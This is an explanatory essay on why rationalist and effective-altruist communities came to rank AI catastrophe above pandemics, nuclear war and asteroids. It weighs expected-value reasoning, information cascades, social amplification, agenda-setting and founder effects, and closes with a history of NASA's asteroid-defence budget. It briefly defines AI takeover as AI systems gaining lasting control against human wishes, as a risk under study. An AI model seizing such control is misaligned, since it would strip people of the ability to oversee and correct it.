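# How AI Catastrophic Risk Came to Outrank Other Low-Probability Threats

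## The question, the communities and the rival risks

Since about 2000, a few connected communities, most of them in the United States and Britain, have come to rank catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) above pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and other rare disasters. They chiefly fear AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes. Other people worry about AI too, for reasons ranging from lost jobs to biased algorithms, but these communities differ in having compared AI with other ways civilisation might end and ranked it first.

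The ranking is puzzling because, when these communities put AI first, no AI system had caused a disaster on anything like the scale of those caused by pandemics and nuclear weapons. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 killed more than 10 million people. COVID-19 most likely killed over 20 million, according to *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. The United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs in 1945, and the Cold War powers then built arsenals large enough to kill hundreds of millions. Even in 2024, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, found little empirical evidence on how likely an AI catastrophe is or how bad it would be, and little rigorous modelling to fill the gap.

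A history of how people came to rank AI catastrophe above other low-probability threats cannot show whether they are right. People can adopt a true belief because their friends hold it, or reach a false one through careful reasoning.

### The communities

Transhumanists welcome a "post-human" future, in which people use technology to go beyond present human limits. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces the first organisations to study AI risk to this milieu. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded under another name in 2000, at first to speed up the development of advanced AI. Another was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in part to study threats to humanity's survival. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* dates its founding to 2005.

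The rationalist community grew around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Much of its culture comes from a long series of essays by Yudkowsky on how to think clearly. Campos and Schiff describe a group that is drawn to inconvenient conclusions and likes to settle factual and moral questions by calculation.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. A group of Oxford academics named it in 2011. Many of its members hold some form of longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future matter most, or at least a great deal. The movement includes 80,000 Hours, which advises people on which problems to spend their careers on, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy has been the biggest funder of 80,000 Hours.

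These groups overlapped from the start. Bostrom had talked with MIRI's members on mailing lists for more than a decade before publishing *Superintelligence*, the book that brought AI risk to a wide readership. Campos and Schiff add that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became the company's first investor. Because of such ties, when a rationalist blogger, an Oxford philosopher and a grantmaker all rank AI first, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

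### What counts as a catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm severe enough to set back civilisation worldwide. Congress put nearly the same definition into the U.S. Code in 2022, along with a list of examples: pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from "emerging technologies". AI does not appear there by name. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 web page from the Future of Humanity Institute, gives a better sense of scale. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion falls short, while one that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion qualifies. The institute saw no need to draw an exact line between the two.

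An existential risk is a narrower category, covering only human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom (2002) introduced the term in *Existential Risks* for an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Congress's definition includes only extinction. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, suggest using separate terms because writers often conflate the ideas. The choice of definition hardly matters for asteroids but matters a good deal for AI, because a world in which humans lived forever under the control of machines would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition but not under American law.

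AI takeover is one of several kinds of AI catastrophe. 80,000 Hours treats "AI-enabled concentration of power", in which a few people use obedient AI systems to rule everyone else, as a separate problem. Willis and colleagues also consider how AI could worsen nuclear, biological and climate risks. A person can take these other risks seriously and still think takeover is far-fetched.

The choice between the two main definitions affects how the risks compare. If the threshold is 10 million deaths, there are several historical cases, and they make pandemics and wars look like the greater risks. No past event meets a threshold of human extinction. Bostrom called the world wars and the Black Death "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because humanity as a whole recovered from them.

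*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) argues that the danger lies more in new technology than in nature. Humans have survived volcanoes, asteroids and natural disease for hundreds of thousands of years, so any of these is unlikely to wipe them out in the next hundred. They have no such record of surviving advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology or machine intelligence. This is a good reason not to treat the absence of past AI catastrophes as evidence that AI is safe. But the argument lowers the estimated risk from natural hazards without supplying an estimate for AI. It also applies equally to engineered viruses, so it cannot explain why AI should rank above them.

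### The rival risks

In 2002 Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth in a list of sudden ways intelligent life on Earth could go extinct, ordered roughly by probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. Third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone switches it off. An engineered pathogen was fifth, natural disease ninth and asteroids tenth. Bostrom left out supervolcanoes and solar flares as too unlikely to kill everyone, and he offered the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim.

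80,000 Hours currently ranks loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics as the top three problems, and calls them "nearly tied". It ranks great power conflict and climate change lower.

The table sets out AI's main rivals. Its estimates of likelihood come from Willis and colleagues.

| Threat | How it could become a catastrophe | Record or estimate |
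|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemics | A new disease spreads worldwide | Influenza in 1918–1920 and COVID-19 each killed over 10 million people |
| Engineered pandemics | A pathogen that someone has built or altered spreads, by accident or design | Little evidence for any estimate |
| Nuclear war | Explosions kill hundreds of millions; indirect effects could kill billions | Two bombs used in war, both in 1945; estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% |
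| Extreme climate change | Warming above 4°C damages ecosystems and economies | Probability below 1% |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Self-replicating machines the size of bacteria consume the biosphere | Hypothetical: nobody has built one |
| Asteroids | An object about 3 km wide devastates the globe | About once in 10 million years |
| Supervolcanoes | Ash and sulphur gases disrupt the climate | About once in 15,000 years |
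| Geomagnetic storms | A solar eruption disturbs Earth's magnetic field and disables power grids | The strongest storm on record struck in 1859 |

The evidence is best for asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, which have left craters and old lava. It is thinnest for engineered pathogens and for AI, where Willis and colleagues gave no probability and called the likelihood "deeply uncertain". The problems that now top 80,000 Hours' list are therefore among those with the least data. The communities that put AI first used a method of comparison in which a track record is only one input, so their ranking will seem perverse to anyone who wants a track record before acting.

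### Expected value and the three tests

The method starts from expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. With about 8 billion people alive, a project that lowers the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point saves 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million lives in expectation, a figure that 80,000 Hours uses. The project will very probably make no difference, but by this measure it is still worth eighty times as much as one that is certain to save a million people.

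Longtermists also count the people who would live later if humanity survived. Bostrom supposed that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, which makes at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) is then worth 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup> = 100 million lives. If only people now alive count, the same cut is worth 80 lives. The whole difference comes from Bostrom's openly stated ethical assumption that the value of lives adds up and that it does not matter when a life is lived or whether the person already exists.

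The same assumption lowers nuclear war's ranking. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, judged the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody to be far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might have a billion years ahead of them. A threat that would probably leave survivors therefore ranks much lower than one that might kill everyone, even if the first is more likely. 80,000 Hours thinks an all-out nuclear war would probably leave over half the world's population alive.

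The stakes of an existential risk are so large that almost any probability above zero yields an enormous expected loss, whether the threat is AI, nanotechnology or an engineered virus. That gives no reason to put AI first, so people choosing among these risks have to judge how likely each one is and how much an extra person or dollar could do about it.

Effective altruists use three tests for cause prioritisation, which means ranking problems by how much good extra money or work on each would do. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* asks how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem, how solvable it is and how neglected it is. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls the tests scale, solvability and neglectedness, and adds personal fit for someone choosing a job.

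The tests can be made exact. 80,000 Hours came to define solvability as the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve, as *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains. With definitions of that kind the three quantities multiply together:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

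The last factor is neglectedness, which can change a ranking substantially. 80,000 Hours puts yearly spending very roughly at $1 billion on AI alignment and control (making AI systems act as people intend, and limiting the damage if they do not), $10 billion on catastrophic pandemics and $100 billion on climate change. An extra $10 million would raise spending by 1% for AI, 0.1% for pandemics or 0.01% for climate change. If the three problems were equally large and equally solvable, an extra dollar would do ten times as much good on AI as on pandemics and a hundred times as much as on climate change.

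How neglected a risk looks depends on which spending is counted. The world spent around $130 billion on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks in 2024. 80,000 Hours excludes most of that, reasoning that vaccines for known diseases, or defences against anthrax, would do little against a new engineered virus. This is sensible, but it makes pandemics look thirteen times more neglected than the raw total would. The climate figure leaves out more than $1 trillion of private and public finance. Including it would make climate look far less neglected, so not every such choice helps AI's case.

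Multiplying estimates can produce extreme results. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours in 2016 scored AI risk as over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest of its ten areas. The scale was logarithmic, with two points for each factor of ten, and readers could change the assumptions in a quiz. Multiplication also compounds errors, so three guesses that are each ten times too high give an answer a thousand times too high.

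### Four kinds of priority

"AI became the top priority" can mean that people call it the most pressing problem, give it the most money or spend their careers on it, or that the public gives it the most attention. AI's rank has differed across these four measures.

80,000 Hours ranks AI first, but the wider world has long spent far more on climate and biodefence. Philanthropists alone give $6–10 billion a year to climate work, and climate finance from all sources totals about $1.6 trillion. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, compared with millions on climate change or global health. It also concedes that "it can feel like all anyone is talking about is AI", and the subject does get a great deal of public attention despite its small workforce.

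Public attention was elsewhere for most of this period. In a 2019 survey of more than 10,000 people aged 18 to 25 in 22 countries, 41% named climate change as one of the most important issues facing the world, making it the most common answer. Beard and colleagues report that respondents to the World Economic Forum's 2022 global risks survey, an annual poll of its members and stakeholders, saw environmental risks as the five most critical long-term threats.

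Effective altruists rank AI high partly because everyone else spends little on it, since neglectedness is one of their tests. The ranking is a claim about where the next dollar or the next graduate should go, so someone who accepts it can still believe that the world should spend more in total on climate than on AI. It can be checked against a prediction that AI will fall in the ranking as money and people move into AI safety, unless those who draw it up also come to think the danger is greater or easier to reduce.

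## Three theories, two rival explanations and what each predicts

Extra money for AI safety should lower AI's rank only if the people who rank the risks respond to spending and evidence. Social scientists have described other ways a group can come to rate a danger more highly. They have studied how people copy one another's fears (availability cascades), how news of a danger changes as people pass it on (the social amplification of risk), and how some problems get attention at the expense of others (agenda-setting). The two rival explanations are simpler. The communities may have compared the risks and ranked AI highest, or their founders may have already feared AI and later members adopted that fear.

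### Availability cascades

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. It misleads them when the examples in the news are unrepresentative. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, point out that collisions with deer killed 100 people in the United States in 1996. They argue that Americans fear industrial waste dumps far more than deer because the press reports on dumps constantly and on deer hardly at all.

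In an availability cascade, the shortcut reinforces itself. Someone voices a fear, others can then recall it more easily and find it more plausible, and some of them voice it too. They may join in for two reasons. In an informational cascade, people who lack good information of their own believe a claim because others seem to believe it. In a reputational cascade, people profess a belief or keep quiet about a doubt to win approval.

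The two motives reinforce each other. Suppose two people say that a waste dump is poisoning their town. Their neighbour Paul is unconvinced but agrees aloud because he does not want to seem callous. Mary hears all three and becomes sincerely alarmed, though she would have felt safe had she known of Paul's doubts.

The main example in Kuran and Sunstein is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State where a chemical company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953. A neighbourhood later grew up around it. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and local papers ran frightening stories. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door to organise protests, and her group took coffins to the state capitol to stay in the news. State and federal authorities eventually agreed to move more than 900 families. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which set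 aside $1.6 billion over five years to clean up such sites. Yet follow-up studies, according to Kuran and Sunstein, found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents.

They call people like Gibbs "availability entrepreneurs", meaning activists who publicise selected incidents in the hope of starting a cascade. The term does not imply bad faith. Most of these activists probably believe in the danger, partly because their friends do.

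Once a cascade is under way, doubters have good reason to keep quiet. People who share the alarm don't have to explain themselves, while sceptics have to justify their doubts at length. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may still express concern to protect himself in case the public later decides otherwise. Newcomers then hear fewer objections, and eventually nobody thinks of them. Kuran and Sunstein recommend anonymous polls to find out what people really think.

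They also allow for "local" cascades, which spread through one subgroup but not through the rest of society. A network of a few thousand people who read the same blogs and work for one another's organisations could have its own cascade while most of the public paid no attention.

### How often a herd is wrong

Economists have worked out the mathematics of the informational part. In the simplest model in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), people decide one after another whether to endorse a claim, such as that a certain risk is serious. The claim is initially as likely to be true as false. Each person has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, which in this example is right two times in three. People can see earlier decisions but not the signals behind them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own signal.

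1. Ann's signal supports the claim. Such a signal is twice as likely if the claim is true (2/3) as if it is false (1/3), so the odds move from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, and she endorses it.
2. Bob's signal supports it too. The odds are now 4 to 1, and he endorses it. Had his signal pointed the other way, the evidence would have balanced and he would have rejected the claim, so everyone can work out his signal from his choice.
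3. Carol's signal goes against the claim, which halves the odds to 2 to 1. She endorses it anyway.
4. Dan knows that Carol would have endorsed the claim whatever her signal, so he learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same 4 to 1 odds that she did and also endorses the claim, as does everyone after him.

If Ann and Bob disagree, their signals cancel out and the next two people start afresh. A herd forms as soon as such a pair agrees, which happens within the first four people about 80% of the time. Both members of a pair are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The chance that the herd is right is therefore

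(4/9) ÷ (4/9 + 1/9) = 4/5

The herd settles on the wrong answer one time in five, however many people join it. Independent voters are wrong less often, and they keep getting more accurate as a group as their number grows.

| Who decides | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 1 in 3 |
| A herd whose members toss a coin when the evidence balances | 2 in 7 |
| A herd whose members follow their own signal when the evidence balances | 1 in 5 |
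| A majority of 9 independent voters | About 1 in 7 |
| A majority of 101 independent voters | Less than 1 in 1,000 |

Bikhchandani and colleagues use the coin toss in their basic model. The toss makes the herd less accurate because Bob's endorsement might reflect only the toss.

An admired first mover can make things worse. If everyone knows that Ann's signal is slightly more reliable than their own, Bob and everyone else will defer to her even when their own signals disagree. The group then relies on one person's evidence and is wrong almost one time in three. This matters for small communities in which many members learned the subject from the same few writers.

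Cascades of this kind break easily. Suppose a public report, no more reliable than one private signal, contradicts a herd that followed Ann and Bob. The odds drop from 4:1 to 2:1, and the next person whose own signal is negative sees balanced evidence and dissents. A shared opinion is much harder to overturn where people fear disapproval, because a doubter who sees the report may still say nothing.

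In the model, a group can avoid a cascade if people see one another's signals as well as their choices. The evidence would then accumulate, and the group would almost certainly settle on the right answer. Long public arguments reveal some of these signals, but a hundred people who have all read the same essay share only one signal.

Stating a probability instead of a yes or no also helps. Carol, with her contrary signal, would put the claim at 2/3, while someone with a favourable signal would say 8/9, so Dan could tell which signal she had. Rationalists often state their beliefs as probabilities, which should make informational cascades less likely among them. But decisions about careers and grants are usually yes or no, and others learn little even from a stated probability if its author has adjusted it towards what friends say.

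### Why a cascade can carry a true belief

The herd's belief can be true in this model. In the example the herd is right four times in five, while a person who ignores everyone else is right only two times in three. Carol acts sensibly when she sets her own signal aside. Similarly, people rely on others when they accept that smoking causes cancer, since hardly any of them have read the studies.

Kuran and Sunstein add that cascades can do good. If people who mind second-hand smoke stay quiet because they expect to look petty for complaining, an activist who starts a cascade of complaints may leave most people better off. Someone who warned early about a real but unfamiliar danger would face the same difficulty and might use the same tactics.

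Evidence of a cascade should therefore reduce the weight given to the number of believers. If a thousand people reached the same view independently, their agreement would be close to proof. If 998 of them followed the first two, the odds still favour the claim, but only by 4 to 1. Anyone who wants better odds has to examine the arguments directly.

The theory has weaknesses. Kuran and Sunstein regard all three cases they describe at length as false alarms, and cases chosen as examples of error cannot show how often cascades go wrong. Outside observers also cannot easily tell whether people are copying one another or responding to the same good evidence at different speeds. Finally, the theory can fit almost any outcome, because a cascade may spread alarm or complacency and, as Kuran and Sunstein concede, may start from an event too small for historians to find.

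A theory built on memorable incidents also fits AI takeover poorly, because no takeover has ever happened. Films, novels or striking demonstrations of what AI can do might stand in for real cases. But then the theory needs a reason why the films led this group, and not filmgoers in general, to put AI first.

### Social amplification of risk

Some hazards that experts consider minor cause an uproar, while others that kill many people cause little concern. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) offered a framework to explain this mismatch, comparing society to a chain of transmitters. An accident, discovery or report sends out signals, or pieces of information about a risk. These pass through "amplification stations" such as scientists, government agencies, the news media, activist groups and circles of friends. Each station drops some of the information,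 strengthens or weakens the rest, interprets it according to its own values and passes on a new message.

Four features of the information matter most: how much of it there is, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what images it calls up. By this account, a public quarrel among experts tends to increase fear, even if half of them offer reassurance, because listeners conclude that nobody understands the danger.

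The public's response to an event also depends on what people think it signals about future risk. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, since people roughly understand how trains fail. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can cause widespread alarm, because people take it as a warning of worse to come. Early AI failures could cause similar alarm even if they did little damage.

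Kasperson and colleagues compare the later consequences to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. The radiation released in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant will probably kill nobody, but the accident led to stricter regulation, stronger opposition to nuclear power and heavy losses for the plant's owner. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, worldwide sales of the cheese fell by more than a quarter, and French makers who had nothing to do with the contamination lost sales too.

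Stations can also play a danger down, which the framework calls attenuation. The 1988 examples were smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which social media amplified a danger for some audiences while attenuating it for others. In principle, then, AI risk could come to seem more serious to effective altruists while the wider public dismissed it.

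Evidence supports some parts of this account. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an earlier experiment in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the perceived risk grew on the way. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, found that social processes strongly influenced the social and economic damage. It also found that the amplification was systematically related to features of the hazards themselves, so heavy coverage of a risk is not a sign that people have invented it.

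Critics have objected from the start that "amplification" presumes a true size of risk from which the public's view departs. Kasperson and colleagues deny that a "true" risk can be set against a "distorted" one. Yet they frame their puzzle around risks that experts judge to be minor, which makes the experts' judgement the benchmark. The James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic* argues that the framework has no scale for judging how much concern is too much. It also criticises the framework for conflating two meanings of amplification, that people talk about a risk more and that the risk does more harm.

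The objection is especially serious for AI. Researchers can compare public concern about radon with counts of lung cancer deaths, but they have no deaths from AI takeover to count. Anyone who says that effective altruists have amplified the risk, or that everyone else has attenuated it, must already have decided how big it is.

Critics also complain that nobody can test the framework, because any outcome counts as either amplification or attenuation. In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues accept that it is a framework, not a theory. They report that researchers on the American opioid crisis found it useful for organising the history but not for predicting when a response would be inadequate. For AI, too, it is most useful as a list of things to look for: who passed the warnings on, what they added or left out, and which audiences listened.

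### Agenda-setting

A problem can gain attention without anyone changing their mind about how dangerous it is. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most, and compared the answers with news coverage. The voters' priorities closely matched those of the press. Most later comparisons of public priorities with news coverage have found a correlation of at least 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match.

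*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how researchers then moved from studying which issues get attention to studying which aspects of an issue do. The distinction matters for AI because a newspaper can run a story about AI every day without ever mentioning extinction.

A correlation between news coverage and readers' concern does not show which influenced the other, because editors may cover what readers already worry about. Researchers have to establish which changed first, and even then an outside event may have caused both changes.

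Three other accounts deal mainly with governments and public debate. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described three "streams" that run largely independently: problems that people notice, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the national mood. When the streams meet, a "policy window" briefly opens, and advocates who have a proposal ready, which they may have been promoting for years, can get it adopted. A sudden, visible "focusing event", such as a plane crash, often opens the window.

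In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why attention tends to move in jumps. A small group of specialists controls a policy for long periods, while most people accept the group's picture of it. Opponents break that control by changing the picture and taking the issue to another authority, such as a court or a different committee of Congress. The picture of American nuclear power changed in this way, from a symbol of progress to a source of dread.

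In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described a five-stage cycle in which public attention to a problem rises and then fades. At first only specialists care about the problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and is confident of solving it. People next realise how much a solution would cost, interest declines, and the problem finally enters a long period of occasional attention. Agencies and programmes founded at the height of the alarm often survive.

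The public response to genetically modified food followed part of this pattern. According to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, people saw more risk in it as press coverage increased, and the effect appeared to shrink when coverage declined. But they kept seeing fewer benefits in it for at least a year, so opinion does not necessarily return to where it started when attention fades.

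These accounts are better at describing change than at forecasting it. Observers can usually identify a policy window only after someone has used it, and a theory of sudden jumps does not predict when they will happen. Downs's cycle has exceptions, since some problems stay prominent for decades.

Agenda-setting theorists also had mass audiences and governments in mind, not movements whose members read long essays about probability. Their ideas can still apply to such a movement if its blogs and career guides influence which problems members think about at all. A member who hears about AI every week and about supervolcanoes once a year may never compare the two risks.

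### Reasoned comparison and the founder effect

The communities themselves would mostly give a simpler explanation. They set out to compare problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability, and AI scored well. On this view, AI rose because the arguments and evidence favoured it over other risks. This explanation predicts that people who change their estimates of those three quantities will also change their ranking.

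A published calculation does not prove that reasoning produced the ranking. When nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe, someone who already favours AI as the top priority can easily choose inputs that put it first, perhaps without noticing. The reasoning explanation is most convincing when people stated in advance what would change their minds and then followed through, or when they reached a conclusion that was awkward for them.

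The founder effect takes its name from genetics. When a few individuals start a new population, their descendants carry whatever genes the founders happened to have, useful or not. A movement can inherit a priority in a similar way. Founders who already fear AI write the introductory texts, hire people who find those texts persuasive and direct donors to like-minded projects. People who disagree mostly do not join, or they leave. The group can end up nearly unanimous without anyone changing their mind, hiding a doubt or copying others.

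MIRI predates effective altruism by a decade, which supports this explanation. But a founder effect better explains why a priority lasts than why it rises. If the movement had simply inherited Bostrom's 2002 list, nanotechnology would still be at the top. The explanation also leaves open why the founders feared AI, and they may have had good reasons.

### Telling the explanations apart

The five explanations can all be partly true. A founder might have reasoned carefully, newcomers might have followed the founder in a cascade, and journalists might have amplified the result. Each explanation can account for AI's rise in the ranking, so distinguishing between them requires evidence that is more likely under one than under another.

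The timing of changes in rank is one source of such evidence, but the most famous dates are the least useful. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 was both a vivid public event and a sign of technical progress, so a rise in concern afterwards is consistent with nearly every explanation. Events that were mainly one or the other are more useful, such as a disaster from which specialists learned little or a technical advance that few people outside the field noticed.

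Researchers can look for hidden doubts by comparing what people say anonymously with what they say under their own names. A gap would suggest a reputational cascade, but an informational cascade could exist without a gap, because its members sincerely believe what they say.

Reasoned comparison becomes a more likely explanation if capable people with no ties to these communities move towards the insiders' view after studying the arguments for months, and a less likely one if they don't. But outsiders have habits and loyalties of their own that could keep them from changing their minds, and those who volunteer may be easier to persuade because they already find the subject interesting.

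Dated grants and documents can show whether funding came before or after belief in the risk. If a funder investigated the field, changed position and then paid for work in it, that fits reasoned comparison, provided the investigation could have reached a different conclusion. If donors were convinced from the start and the people they paid went on to convince others, a founder effect is more likely. Funding can also discourage dissent, because people are often reluctant to contradict whoever pays their salary.

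| Question | Availability cascade | Social amplification | Agenda-setting | Reasoned comparison | Founder effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI's rank follow vivid events or technical progress? | Vivid events and often-repeated stories | Events that seem to warn of worse to come | Focusing events, with sudden jumps | Technical progress, new arguments and changes in spending | Neither: rank stays near where the founders put it |
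| Do insiders hide doubts? | Yes, if the cascade is reputational | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Rarely: private and public views match | Rarely: doubters stay away or leave |
| Do outsiders who study the arguments agree? | Less than insiders do | It depends on whom they trust | No clear prediction | Mostly, after enough study | Mostly not |
| Does attention fade? | It can collapse on contrary news, unless social pressure props it up | It rises and falls with coverage, but some effects last | Usually, though new institutions survive | Only if the evidence weakens or the field becomes crowded | Not while the founders or their recruits are in charge |
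| Does money lead or follow belief? | It follows, then adds to the pressure to agree | It follows as a ripple effect, then pays for more warnings | It follows public or political attention | It follows an investigation | It leads: early believers pay for the spread of their view |

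## Asteroids: a rare threat that governments took up

An asteroid impact large enough to damage civilisation worldwide is among the least likely of the global catastrophic risks. Yet the United States has searched for such asteroids since 1998, and NASA now spends about $300 million a year on finding asteroids and learning to deflect them. Scientists, Congress and NASA brought this about with little help from effective altruists, who rank the threat low and put AI first.

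### From a layer of clay to an act of Congress

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and two chemists reported unusually large amounts of iridium in a thin layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. The team proposed that an asteroid about 10 km wide had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block sunlight. Geologists later identified a huge buried crater of the right age in Mexico.

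Congress told NASA in 1990 to study how to search for dangerous asteroids. In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some wider than the Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes. The House of Representatives asked for a survey the same year. In 1998 Congress set a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km wide within ten years. Two Hollywood films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out that summer, but they do not explain Congress's interest, which dated from 1990.

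The goal was also based on estimates of how many people impacts would kill. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection* (2013), a brief investigation of whether donors should enter the field, collects these estimates. Researchers had estimated that impacts would kill perhaps 3,000 people a year when averaged over very long periods, about as many as die in airliner crashes. Almost all of those deaths would come from extremely rare collisions with objects more than 1.5 to 3 km wide, so it made sense to look for the largest objects first. This is the kind of expected-value reasoning that effective altruists use, except that it doesn't count future generations.

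In 2005 Congress added a harder goal for NASA, to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but gave it no money for the task. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, described objects of that size as a very significant threat if they strike in or near cities.

### What moved the budget

For five years after the 2005 law, the search received less than $4 million a year, less than NASA spent on travel for its headquarters staff. That comparison comes from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019), a history by the policy chief of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. The table lists the later budgets alongside events. Its figures up to 2019 are from Dreier, and the sources for the rest follow in the text.

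| Budget year | What was happening | NASA's budget for asteroid detection and defence |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | The search for 140-metre asteroids has a legal deadline but no new money | $3.7 million |
| 2012 | NASA plans to send astronauts to an asteroid | $20.4 million |
| 2013 | An asteroid explodes over Chelyabinsk, Russia | $20.5 million |
| 2014 | NASA plans to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon | $40.5 million |
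| 2019 | NASA is building DART, a spacecraft to test deflection | $157 million |
| 2022 | DART hits its target | About $200 million (expected) |
| 2024 | NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope | $296.7 million |
| 2026 | First budget proposal since the alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4 | At least $300 million |

The Chelyabinsk explosion looks like a classic focusing event. On 15 February 2013, an asteroid that nobody had detected because it approached from the direction of the Sun exploded over a populated region. Beard and colleagues report that the shock wave damaged more than 7,000 buildings and injured about 1,400 people, mostly through broken glass. On the same day, a 45-metre asteroid narrowly missed the Earth. Two Democrats in Congress called for more spending, and a Republican committee chairman announced a hearing.

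NASA's asteroid budget doubled the next year, but Dreier argues that the explosion probably did not cause the rise, because the White House had already chosen the figure. Dreier says the budget rose because asteroids had become useful to the astronaut programme. In 2010 the government dropped its plan to return to the Moon and chose an asteroid as a destination, so NASA needed to know where suitable asteroids were. The 2014 increase accompanied a plan to bring a small asteroid to the Moon for astronauts to explore. In both years NASA gave human spaceflight as a reason for the extra money.

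DART had a similar start. Congress began paying for it in 2017, before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier attributes this to the needs of the project's manager, a Maryland laboratory that was finishing another spacecraft and had no planetary mission of its own to build next. In September 2022 DART crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and posed no danger to the Earth. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit by 32 minutes. A similar push to a threatening asteroid, given years in advance, would make it reach the Earth's path too early or too late to hit.

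Beard and colleagues give Chelyabinsk more credit. They say it motivated governments to prepare for impacts, and cite the preparedness strategy that the White House issued in 2018. The two accounts are compatible, because striking events seem to have helped produce studies, targets and strategies, while large sums of money came when asteroid work also served someone else's purpose.

In December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 40 to 90 metres wide that soon caused alarm. By 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 at 3.1%, the highest it had ever given for an object of that size. Within a week the estimate was close to zero. This kind of rise and sudden fall is normal. Early observations leave a long strip of space in which the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact, and the Earth fills a small part of it. Better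 observations shorten the strip, so the Earth fills more of it and the estimated chance of impact rises. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the estimate falls to almost zero.

A few months later the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47%, but NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) included $304.2 million for planetary defence, slightly more than in 2024. Congress rejected most of the cuts in January 2026. It gave NEO Surveyor alone $300 million, more than the $266.3 million requested, according to *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026). NASA had not published a full breakdown by April, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). If the rest of planetary defence received the $38 million that NASA requested, the total for 2026 is about $338 million.

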